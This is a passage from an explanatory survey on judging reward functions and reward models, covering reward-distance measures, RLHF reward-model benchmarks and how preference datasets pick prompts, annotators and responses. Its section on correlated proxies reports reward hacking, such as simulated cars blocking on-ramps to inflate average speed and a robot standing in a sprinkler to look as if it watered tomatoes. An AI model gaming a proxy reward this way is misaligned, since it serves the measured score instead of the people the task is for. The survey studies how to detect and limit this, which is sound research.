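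The constants matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. Changing how STARC measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873, while a similar change to EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052. All the EPIC and DARD figures come from uniform distributions over states and actions, in environments where most transitions were impossible, so they reflect that choice of distribution as well as the methods.

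STARC's definition has no coverage distribution, but the evaluator still has to choose where to measure the distance. The definition includes the environment's real dynamics, and each guarantee holds only for that environment. Skalse and colleagues don't see this as a serious limitation, because an evaluator can use the dynamics of whichever environment the system will work in and only needs to be able to sample from them. That is reasonable for a robot on a known factory floor, but an evaluator can't sample from the deployment environment before a release into conditions that nobody has observed.

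A distribution also comes back when the distance has to be estimated. A computer can go through every transition in a small environment, but in a large one somebody has to sample, and any part the sample misses has no influence on the estimate. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, where states are continuous. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. A reward with a second, less valuable target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the true reward with its sign reversed at 1.71. These estimates are in the right order, but Skalse and colleagues think the method turns all sampling noise into extra distance. If so, such an estimate is good for ranking rewards, but an evaluator can learn little from it about how large the regret could be.

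### When most transitions are missing

EPIC's averages require the reward for moving from a given state to every other state in the sample. Often nobody has those values. A company may have only a log of what a system did and the rewards it received, and no reward function to query for other transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies this case. In one example, a 100-cell grid like the one above, even a complete log would cover at most 1% of the combinations of starting cell, action and ending cell.

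Missing values distort EPIC because the usual estimate adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there should have been, so every gap counts as a zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues took eight states, gave every transition a reward of 1, and shaped the rewards with random potentials a thousand times. EPIC's first step removes constants as well as shaping, so it should return zero each time. It did so when every transition was present. With about a third of the transitions missing, the results had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

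Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance or SRRD, builds its averages from transitions that follow one another in the data:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ the set that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₁ and S₂ respectively. The first three terms in the brackets resemble those of EPIC and DARD, but on their own they would leave some shaping behind, which the last four terms cancel. Two of the seven averages pair states that may never occur in succession, though the sample will usually contain at least some of the transitions needed to compute them.

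Nyanhongo and colleagues bound how much shaping each method can leave behind, relative to the largest value its canonical reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the worst-case limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof assumes that the data is missing almost none of the transitions that the dynamics allow, which is optimistic for sparse data.

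In their first experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues drew two samples, one from a reward and one from a shaped copy of it, on grids of 20 by 20 cells. The correct distance was zero, and SRRD approached it with far fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD needed. The second experiment matters more, because a method that always returned zero would also have passed the first. They computed rewards from the recorded behaviour of different agents and used each distance to guess which agent a reward came from, for 28 combinations of task and reward type, including video games, robot manipulation and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. The margins varied from large to negligible. In a simulated drone battle with one type of learned reward, SRRD identified 78.3% of agents correctly, against 63.7% for EPIC and 65.1% for DARD. On hospital records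 with the same type of reward, EPIC was slightly more accurate than SRRD, at 61.4% against 60.9%.

They left STARC out of these comparisons because of the computation it requires. VAL needs the value of a policy in every state, which takes repeated computation in a small environment and a trained neural network in a large one. They find this somewhat at odds with the aim of avoiding policy training. Skalse and colleagues would answer that evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, and that it is possible wherever reinforcement learning is. But VAL as Skalse and colleagues describe it relies on fresh samples from the environment, which an evaluator with only a log of past behaviour can't get.

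SRRD reduces the error that gaps in the data introduce into the remaining rewards, but it can't recover a disagreement within a gap. In the sparsity experiments, Nyanhongo and colleagues computed each distance over the transitions that both samples contained. A reward like Mirage would still be rated nearly perfect if it were compared on logs from an agent that never went behind the wall.

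## Why a reward checked on one distribution can fail after training

Developers usually check a proxy reward on data from a policy they already have, such as human drivers or an earlier chatbot. Training then produces a new policy, which reaches different situations. The new policy moves towards situations that the proxy scores highly, and some of these score highly only because the proxy is inaccurate there. A proxy can therefore pass a careful check and still produce a bad policy when used for training. For example, Mirage, the hand-written reward in the maze, matched the true reward almost everywhere the expert went, but agents trained on it did badly.

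### A definition that starts from the old policy

Researchers call this failure reward hacking, and it is hard to define. A definition needs a criterion for what counts as a proxy, because training a policy on the true reward with its sign reversed lowers true reward, but nobody would call the reversed reward a proxy. It also needs a threshold, because a mediocre policy hasn't necessarily hacked anything. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) settles both matters by referring to a base policy, the one that exists before training on the proxy begins.

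Their definition uses the occupancy measure μ_π(s, a), which is the share of its time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The average reward of a policy is then

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a).

This is the same kind of sum as M(Q), except that the policy determines the distribution. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over states and actions drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

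One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, where every car drives like a human, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. A policy trained to maximize average speed learns to block the on-ramps with its cars. Traffic on the highway then flows freely and average speed rises, but the drivers on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so data from the base policy contain almost nothing that could expose the error.

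### How much of a gain can be error

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let G be the proxy gain, meaning the rise in average proxy reward from the base policy to the new one, and measure all gains in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ [G − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

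χ² = Σ [μ_π(s, a) − μ_base(s, a)]² / μ_base(s, a).

Because χ² divides by μ_base, the penalty is larger for moving into situations the base policy rarely visited. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some set of situations. If the new policy spends 11% of its time there and otherwise keeps the same proportions, χ² is about 1. If it spends 32% there, χ² is about 10. But if the base policy spent only 0.01% of its time there, χ² reaches about 10 when the new policy spends just 3.2%.

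The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus an error uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. In standardised units, the error has variance 1 − r². Moving to a policy at divergence χ² from the base policy can raise the average of any quantity with variance v by at most √(vχ²). The error can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

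With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the error could be as large as 0.44, so the true gain is at least 0.56/0.9, or about 0.63. The bound guarantees an improvement only while the divergence is below about 5.3. At a divergence of 10, the error could be as large as 1.38, which is more than the whole proxy gain, so true reward could fall.

The four-state example from the discussion of EPIC shows how a high correlation can be misleading. The proxy is badly wrong in the fourth state, but if the base policy visits that state only one time in ten thousand, the correlation is still 0.993. A policy that goes to the fourth state and stays there has a divergence of 9,999. Its proxy gain is about 11.0 standard deviations, but error could account for as much as 12.2, so the bound permits a loss of about 1.23 standard deviations of true reward, and the actual loss is 1.22.

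The bound applies only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. Outside them, χ² is infinite, and the proxy can be wrong by any amount without affecting r. The limit on K in the EPIC theorem exists for the same reason. An evaluator also needs to know r, which requires a sample of true rewards. A weaker correlation lowers the best possible guarantee, even though the bound divides by r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². At a divergence of 1, the best possible guarantee is 0.63 when r is 0.9 and 0.27 when r is 0.5.

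### Penalties that keep a policy close to home

If the danger comes from how far the policy moves, a developer can subtract a penalty for that movement from the reward. Chatbot developers already do this using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new model's choice of responses with the old model's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising the χ² divergence between occupancy measures instead. One reason is that small changes in action can add up to large changes in state. In their simulator of a diabetic patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A second reason is that KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a situation has become, whereas χ² grows with the ratio.

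They tested both penalties in five environments, including traffic and glucose. The third was a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward ignored the political backlash against lockdowns. The fourth was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The fifth was a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

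| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

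In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty brought the true reward below the base policy's level. The occupancy penalty prevented this in every environment and helped most in the glucose one, where the penalty on actions gave no improvement. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the only remaining comparison is between KL and χ², whose results differed by less than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the chatbot on its "true" reward because they found that it could also be hacked with enough training.

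These figures show how well a penalty can work when it is well tuned. For each kind of penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure true reward that freely would have little need for a proxy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea to the worst case. They treat every reward that has correlation r with the proxy as a possible truth, and train the policy to do as well as it can under the least favourable one. For any given policy they solve for that reward exactly, which leads to a sharper bound:

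true gain ≥ rG − √((1 − r²)(χ² − G²)).

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| χ² divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.42 | −0.41 |

At a divergence of 1, a policy can gain a full standard deviation on the proxy only by shifting time towards each situation in exact proportion to its proxy score. This fixes the error's effect, so the true gain must equal r. However, both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the sharper one doesn't let a policy move any further before the guarantee disappears.

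In the same kinds of environment, Liu and colleagues found that their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and stayed competitive on the true reward. Part of this advantage comes from training their policies for the same worst case they then measured. They also excluded runs that entered situations the base policy never reaches from the worst-case scores, and reported the time spent in those situations separately. No bound covers those situations, and the older method's policies sometimes reached them. That method uses a classifier to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation, and the classifier had been trained too little. More training reduced these visits considerably.

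Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the actual correlation were 0.3, a proxy gain of 1 would guarantee an improvement only up to a divergence of about 1.1.

### Which prompts, and whose responses

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to pairs of responses that people, or other AI models, have compared, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is the action.

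The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. If Q(x, y, y′) is the probability that the test includes prompt x with responses y and y′, then

accuracy = Σ Q(x, y, y′) × [1 if the reward model orders y and y′ correctly, 0 if not].

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* which prompts and responses this average should cover. During RLHF, the reward model scores only responses that the current policy generates for prompts in the training set. Public benchmarks use other prompts and responses from other models, so a reward model's accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of how it will perform in training.

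Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data to see how much the choice of data matters. Some prompts came with pairs of responses from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they were about to train, and the rest with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They labelled all the pairs using ArmoRM, a strong reward model that served as the true reward.

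| Prompts paired with Pythia's own responses | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The reward model that is most accurate on Pythia's responses is the least accurate on UltraFeedback's, and vice versa. The usual benchmark would have favoured the model in the bottom row, whose accuracy on the responses it would have to score in training is only nine points better than guessing. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

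### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Even a reward model that is accurate on the right responses can fail to improve the policy much. RLHF usually relies on policy gradient methods, which sample responses, raise the probability of those that score above average and lower the probability of the others. If the responses all get nearly the same score, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy.

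Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both have the same ranking accuracy, but the second model's scores have 1,600 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount, and this bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In this example, the bound is about twelve times as high for the first model.

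Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't really fix low variance, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can rank every possible response perfectly but give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, with large gaps only among responses the policy almost never produces. The same reward model's scores might have high variance under a different policy. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for training some starting policies and much worse for training others. In their experiments, the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

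They also built a reward model that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but compressed the scores, reducing the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Pythia improved much more slowly with this model than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the less accurate models even worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, that advantage faded, and true reward could start to fall.

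After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed reward model, which Razin and colleagues included to make the point, so it doesn't show that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. High variance alone can quickly train a policy in the wrong direction. The public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model they tried, and it produced the largest gains on its own scores but not in true reward.

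### What a benchmark score predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of ranking accuracy. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, collected with their consent. The safety prompts come from an existing test set called CoCoNot. The benchmark's creators wrote the prompts for the Ties domain, where a prompt such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow has several equally right answers. Outside Ties, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

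The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, which is a choice of Q. Ties has 102 prompts and Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, has 495, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. Weighting every prompt equally would change the ranking of some models. Malik and colleagues tested ordinary language models as judges alongside dedicated reward models, and two of their results show this effect.

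| | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Equal domains | Equal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 475 | 160 | 183 | 450 | 495 | 102 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 84.4 |

Neither weighting reflects how often a developer's users ask each kind of question. Malik and colleagues therefore checked whether the score predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark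 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. The benchmark identified some weak reward models but did little to predict how well the rest would work in training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to help, while those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, provided they suited the training set-up. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, such as a reward model built from Llama Instruct and a policy built from Tulu. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

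The contrast between best-of-16 and PPO makes sense if the trouble comes from a shift in which responses the language model produces. Best-of-16 can make any response at most 16 times as likely as it was, so it mostly selects among responses the model already writes. PPO has no such limit and can make a rare response common. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast with other benchmarks, and they advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's recipe within their own set-up rather than use the finished model.

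A benchmark may predict training results better if it is designed for the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of good responses that differ mainly in how well they suit a particular user. The best reward model reached 75.94% in its strongest domain. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate better with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier benchmarks do. They judged those results by the same personal criteria that defined the test pairs, so the test was unusually close to the use.

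### The same accuracy, opposite results

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested ranking accuracy under conditions that should have favoured it. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model, and sometimes negative. The correlations were negative when they instead measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, without the Ties domain and with ArmoRM's preferences as the labels. Since ArmoRM labelled both sets, a difference in labelling standards can't explain why accuracy on the benchmark was a worse predictor of improvement.

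With only 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, and many reward models gave such similar results that their ranking hardly matters. Individual cases are more informative, so this table shows how each language model's true reward changed after training with four of the reward models.

| Reward model | Official RewardBench 2 score | Accuracy on training prompts | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
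|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama 8B) | 84.1 | 79.6% | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.21 | +2.18 |
| GRM (Llama 3B) | none | 85.0% | +0.37 | +0.46 | +0.22 | +2.26 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 39.0 | 82.8% | +0.22 | −1.95 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

InternLM2 was the best of the 13 reward models for training OLMo but did very badly with the smaller Llama. The same pattern appeared when a GPT model compared responses from before and after training. It chose the trained OLMo's response 63% of the time and the trained Llama's 1% of the time. InternLM2's accuracy is 82.8% in both cases because the test uses the same pairs whichever language model will be trained. Skywork V2 had the highest official benchmark score of the 13 but was the second-worst for training both Llama 3B and OLMo.

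### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ranking accuracy treating all mistakes alike. A policy gradient method pushes a response up or down according to its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's current average score. If a reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order but scores both below average, the method pushes both down, and the mistake usually does no harm. Misjudging a response that the policy almost never writes also matters little, because the low probability makes the push tiny.

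Some mistakes in the reward model even help training. In one of their examples, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and everything else has a reward of −1, so the average reward is 0. The push on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one, so the policy settles on the mediocre response and takes a long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.9. The push is then −0.05 on the mediocre response and 0.095 on the best one, so the policy moves directly toward the best response.

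A Qwen model was trained to obey two instructions at once, one of which might be to start its response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other and obeying either earned half the reward, the model could learn only the easy one. When it was rewarded only for obeying both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

From this analysis they developed a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every inferior response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. The average is calculated from ten sampled responses, so the measure depends on the policy. It usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. It also did not predict InternLM2's effect on the smaller Llama. InternLM2 scored 85.0% on the measure, higher than four reward models that improved the same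 language model.

Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each test example by how probable its responses were under the policy. This resembles the P(x)/Q(x) correction for test averages, and it should help if errors on improbable responses are the main cause of the distortion in the score. It didn't help consistently, and they conclude that such errors are not the main cause, at least for these models and this dataset.

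The weights also varied much less than they would in a full correction. The probability of a long response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. Shang and colleagues instead used the average probability per token, to keep the numbers manageable and avoid penalising length. If two 200-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the second counts 1.2 times as much as the first under their scheme, but its actual probability is about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as high. With weights based on actual probabilities, a few examples would determine the whole score.

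Weighting cannot add responses that the test set lacks, and the probabilities are those of the policy before training. To measure the reward model's accuracy partway through training, a developer needs new responses from the policy at that point and someone to judge them, much as DAgger needs an expert available throughout training.

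## How preference datasets choose their prompts, people and responses

Preference datasets hold both new judgements of this kind and the ones the reward model originally learned from. Each entry contains a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator preferred. Whoever builds the dataset has to choose distributions over prompts, annotators and candidate responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward model has to generalise beyond these distributions, to prompts, users and responses that are not in the dataset.

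The formula for ranking accuracy averaged over prompts and responses but treated the correct order of each pair as given. When people disagree, that order depends on whom the designers ask.

### Where the prompts come from

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, largely on prompts that customers had sent to its API, the interface through which outside software uses its models. These were real requests, but they came from one early group of customers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) reports that Anthropic instead had crowdworkers write the prompts that same year and let them talk to the model about any topic.

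Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, wanted conversations on which people would disagree. They recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to concern the participant's values, and two had to concern something controversial in the participant's community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The topics depended heavily on the instructions. Participants tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture when they could ask anything, but raised abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked to discuss something controversial. About two-thirds of the conversations therefore reflect the researchers' instructions as well as the participants' interests.

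Meta's Community Alignment dataset mixes the two approaches. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judged responses to some prompts they had written themselves and some that the researchers had written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, and the table uses the paper's own comparison of the datasets.

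| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Other designers choose prompts because models handle them badly. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wanted to train a model to follow a framework grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts spent about a year questioning three models and kept a prompt only if at least one response was unacceptable. Sencar and colleagues say they weren't seeking a representative sample of what users ask. On 150 new prompts, experts preferred a model trained on the curated answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline model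 in 14.4%. This is good evidence that the training worked on questions like these.

Designers can also choose data for its value in training. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models as annotators and changed one part of the dataset at a time. Simpler scoring instructions raised the trained model's average benchmark score by 1.78 points, better-chosen prompts added 1.07, and better-chosen response pairs added 2.46. The most useful prompts drew responses with similar scores from different models. The most useful pairs contained two good responses whose scores differed by two or three points out of nine. A dataset built this way leaves out most of the bad responses that a reward model may later have to recognise.

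### When people choose their own topics

If annotators pick their own topics, two groups' ratings may differ because the groups asked about different things. Suppose that 70% of people in both groups prefer model X to model Y on cooking, and 40% prefer it on politics. The first group asks about cooking 80% of the time and politics 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. X then wins 64% of the first group's comparisons and 46% of the second's. The groups seem to prefer different models, although they agree on both topics.

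The mix of topics can reverse a real difference between groups. If the second group likes X more, choosing it in 80% of comparisons on cooking and 50% on politics, X still wins only 56% of that group's comparisons overall, against 64% in the first group.

To illustrate this problem, Kirk and colleagues suppose that men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about them. Men would then appear to dislike GPT-4. In their data, women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

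The topic also affects which model people prefer. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial matters but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. To limit the confounding, Kirk and colleagues compared models on a subset in which each participant had equal numbers of the three types of conversation, but people could still choose different topics within each type. Some of these differences in ranking may also be noise, since the ranking of the top ten models varied widely between random samples of 100 people.

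People still prefer different answers when they ask nearly the same question. Kirk and colleagues found this in clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, paired people with prompts at random to remove the link between person and topic. They built 1,586 fictional people from US census records, with added personality traits and values, and took 3,868 prompts from PRISM after filtering out those unlikely to divide opinion. They worried that a model trained on naturally matched data would link each topic with the group that raises it most and adopt that group's opinions. With random pairing, a difference between groups can't come from the mix of topics.

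Using fictional people makes the dataset less realistic. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to each prompt and then rewrote it to suit the fictional person, and Castricato and colleagues assumed that this person would prefer the rewritten version. When GPT-4 played the person and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time, but it had written that answer to please the same character. Castricato and colleagues also checked the role-play against 80 human participants and found substantial agreement. Those participants were imitating the characters too, so the check shows that people and GPT-4 read a profile in similar ways, but not that real people with such profiles would choose the same answers.

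Randomly pairing people with prompts is a good way to test whether two groups want different answers to the same prompt. To predict how satisfied each group will be when using a model, an evaluator needs prompts on the topics that group actually raises. Community Alignment can help with both, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts and annotators also contributed their own prompts.

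### Who gets to judge

Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of annotators matters. They drew random groups from their British and American samples, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups usually picked better models. Groups of only American men picked worse models for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size did.

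A panel can pick models that do well on average but badly for a minority. Models picked by groups of 100 white Americans served the whole American sample slightly better than models picked by representative groups of the same size, but they served non-white participants worse. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown beside up to three others.

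### A response nobody ranks first can decide the winner

The choice of candidate responses has a less obvious effect. Standard reward learning uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a score r(y) and takes the probability that y beats z to be

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If all annotators shared one set of scores and differed only by chance, enough data would recover those scores whichever pairs the designers sampled. When annotators disagree for other reasons, there may be no set of scores that fits every pair, and training fits the common pairs best at the expense of rarer ones.

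Let D(z) be the share of response z in the pool of candidates. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the best fit satisfies

Σ D(z) P(y beats z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

for every response y. The left side is the average share of comparisons that y wins, which voting theorists call its Borda count. The right side rises with r(y). So the response with the higher Borda count always gets the higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for uniformly sampled pairs in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern and colleagues set out the version for any D.

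Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

| | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average with c in the pool | Average without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | – |

With c in the pool, the reward model scores b highest. Without c, a beats b by 60 to 40. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each response's comparison with itself as a tie, which changes the averages to 0.63 for b and 0.57 for a but not their order.) Everybody prefers b to c, yet c's presence decides which response wins. The formula implies that b overtakes a once c makes up more than 20% of the pool, so c can be less common than the other two.

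b could be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators put a at the bottom. But a beats each rival head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over such a response among the known failures of Borda. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability, which critics think rewards bland answers. To choose between a and b, we would need to know how strongly people feel, and comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that omit the grants, although a minority badly needs to know about them.

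Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This small processing step can change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, and response a comes first even with c in the pool. Annotators could produce the same result by lying. If the 60% who favour a claimed to prefer c to b, the average for b would fall to 0.4.

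Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, trace the effect through to the finished policy. They study Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(s × W(y)),

where π_ref is the model before training, s sets how hard the training pushes, and W(y) is the average win rate of y against the pool. With s = 10 and the three responses equally common, a policy that began by writing a and b equally often ends up writing b almost twice as often as a.

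Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling the pool always gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other. If such a response exists, some pool will give it the highest probability, but finding that pool requires knowing something about the preferences beforehand. They also show that for some sets of preferences, the designer can put the best response in any position except last by changing the pool.

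The pool can't affect the order if every trio of responses meets one condition. When a beats b more often than not, and b beats c more often than not, a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition. The three responses in the table don't, because b beats c every time but a beats c only 60% of the time.

### Near-copies in the pool

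Language models often give the same answer in several wordings, so the pool may contain near-copies, which voting theorists call clones. These can change the winner even when nobody's opinion changes. In the three-response case, if the model produces four versions of a, one of b and one of c, the share of c falls to one in six, below the 20% threshold, and a wins. Four versions of b and one each of a and c would have the same effect, so b would lose its lead by appearing more often.

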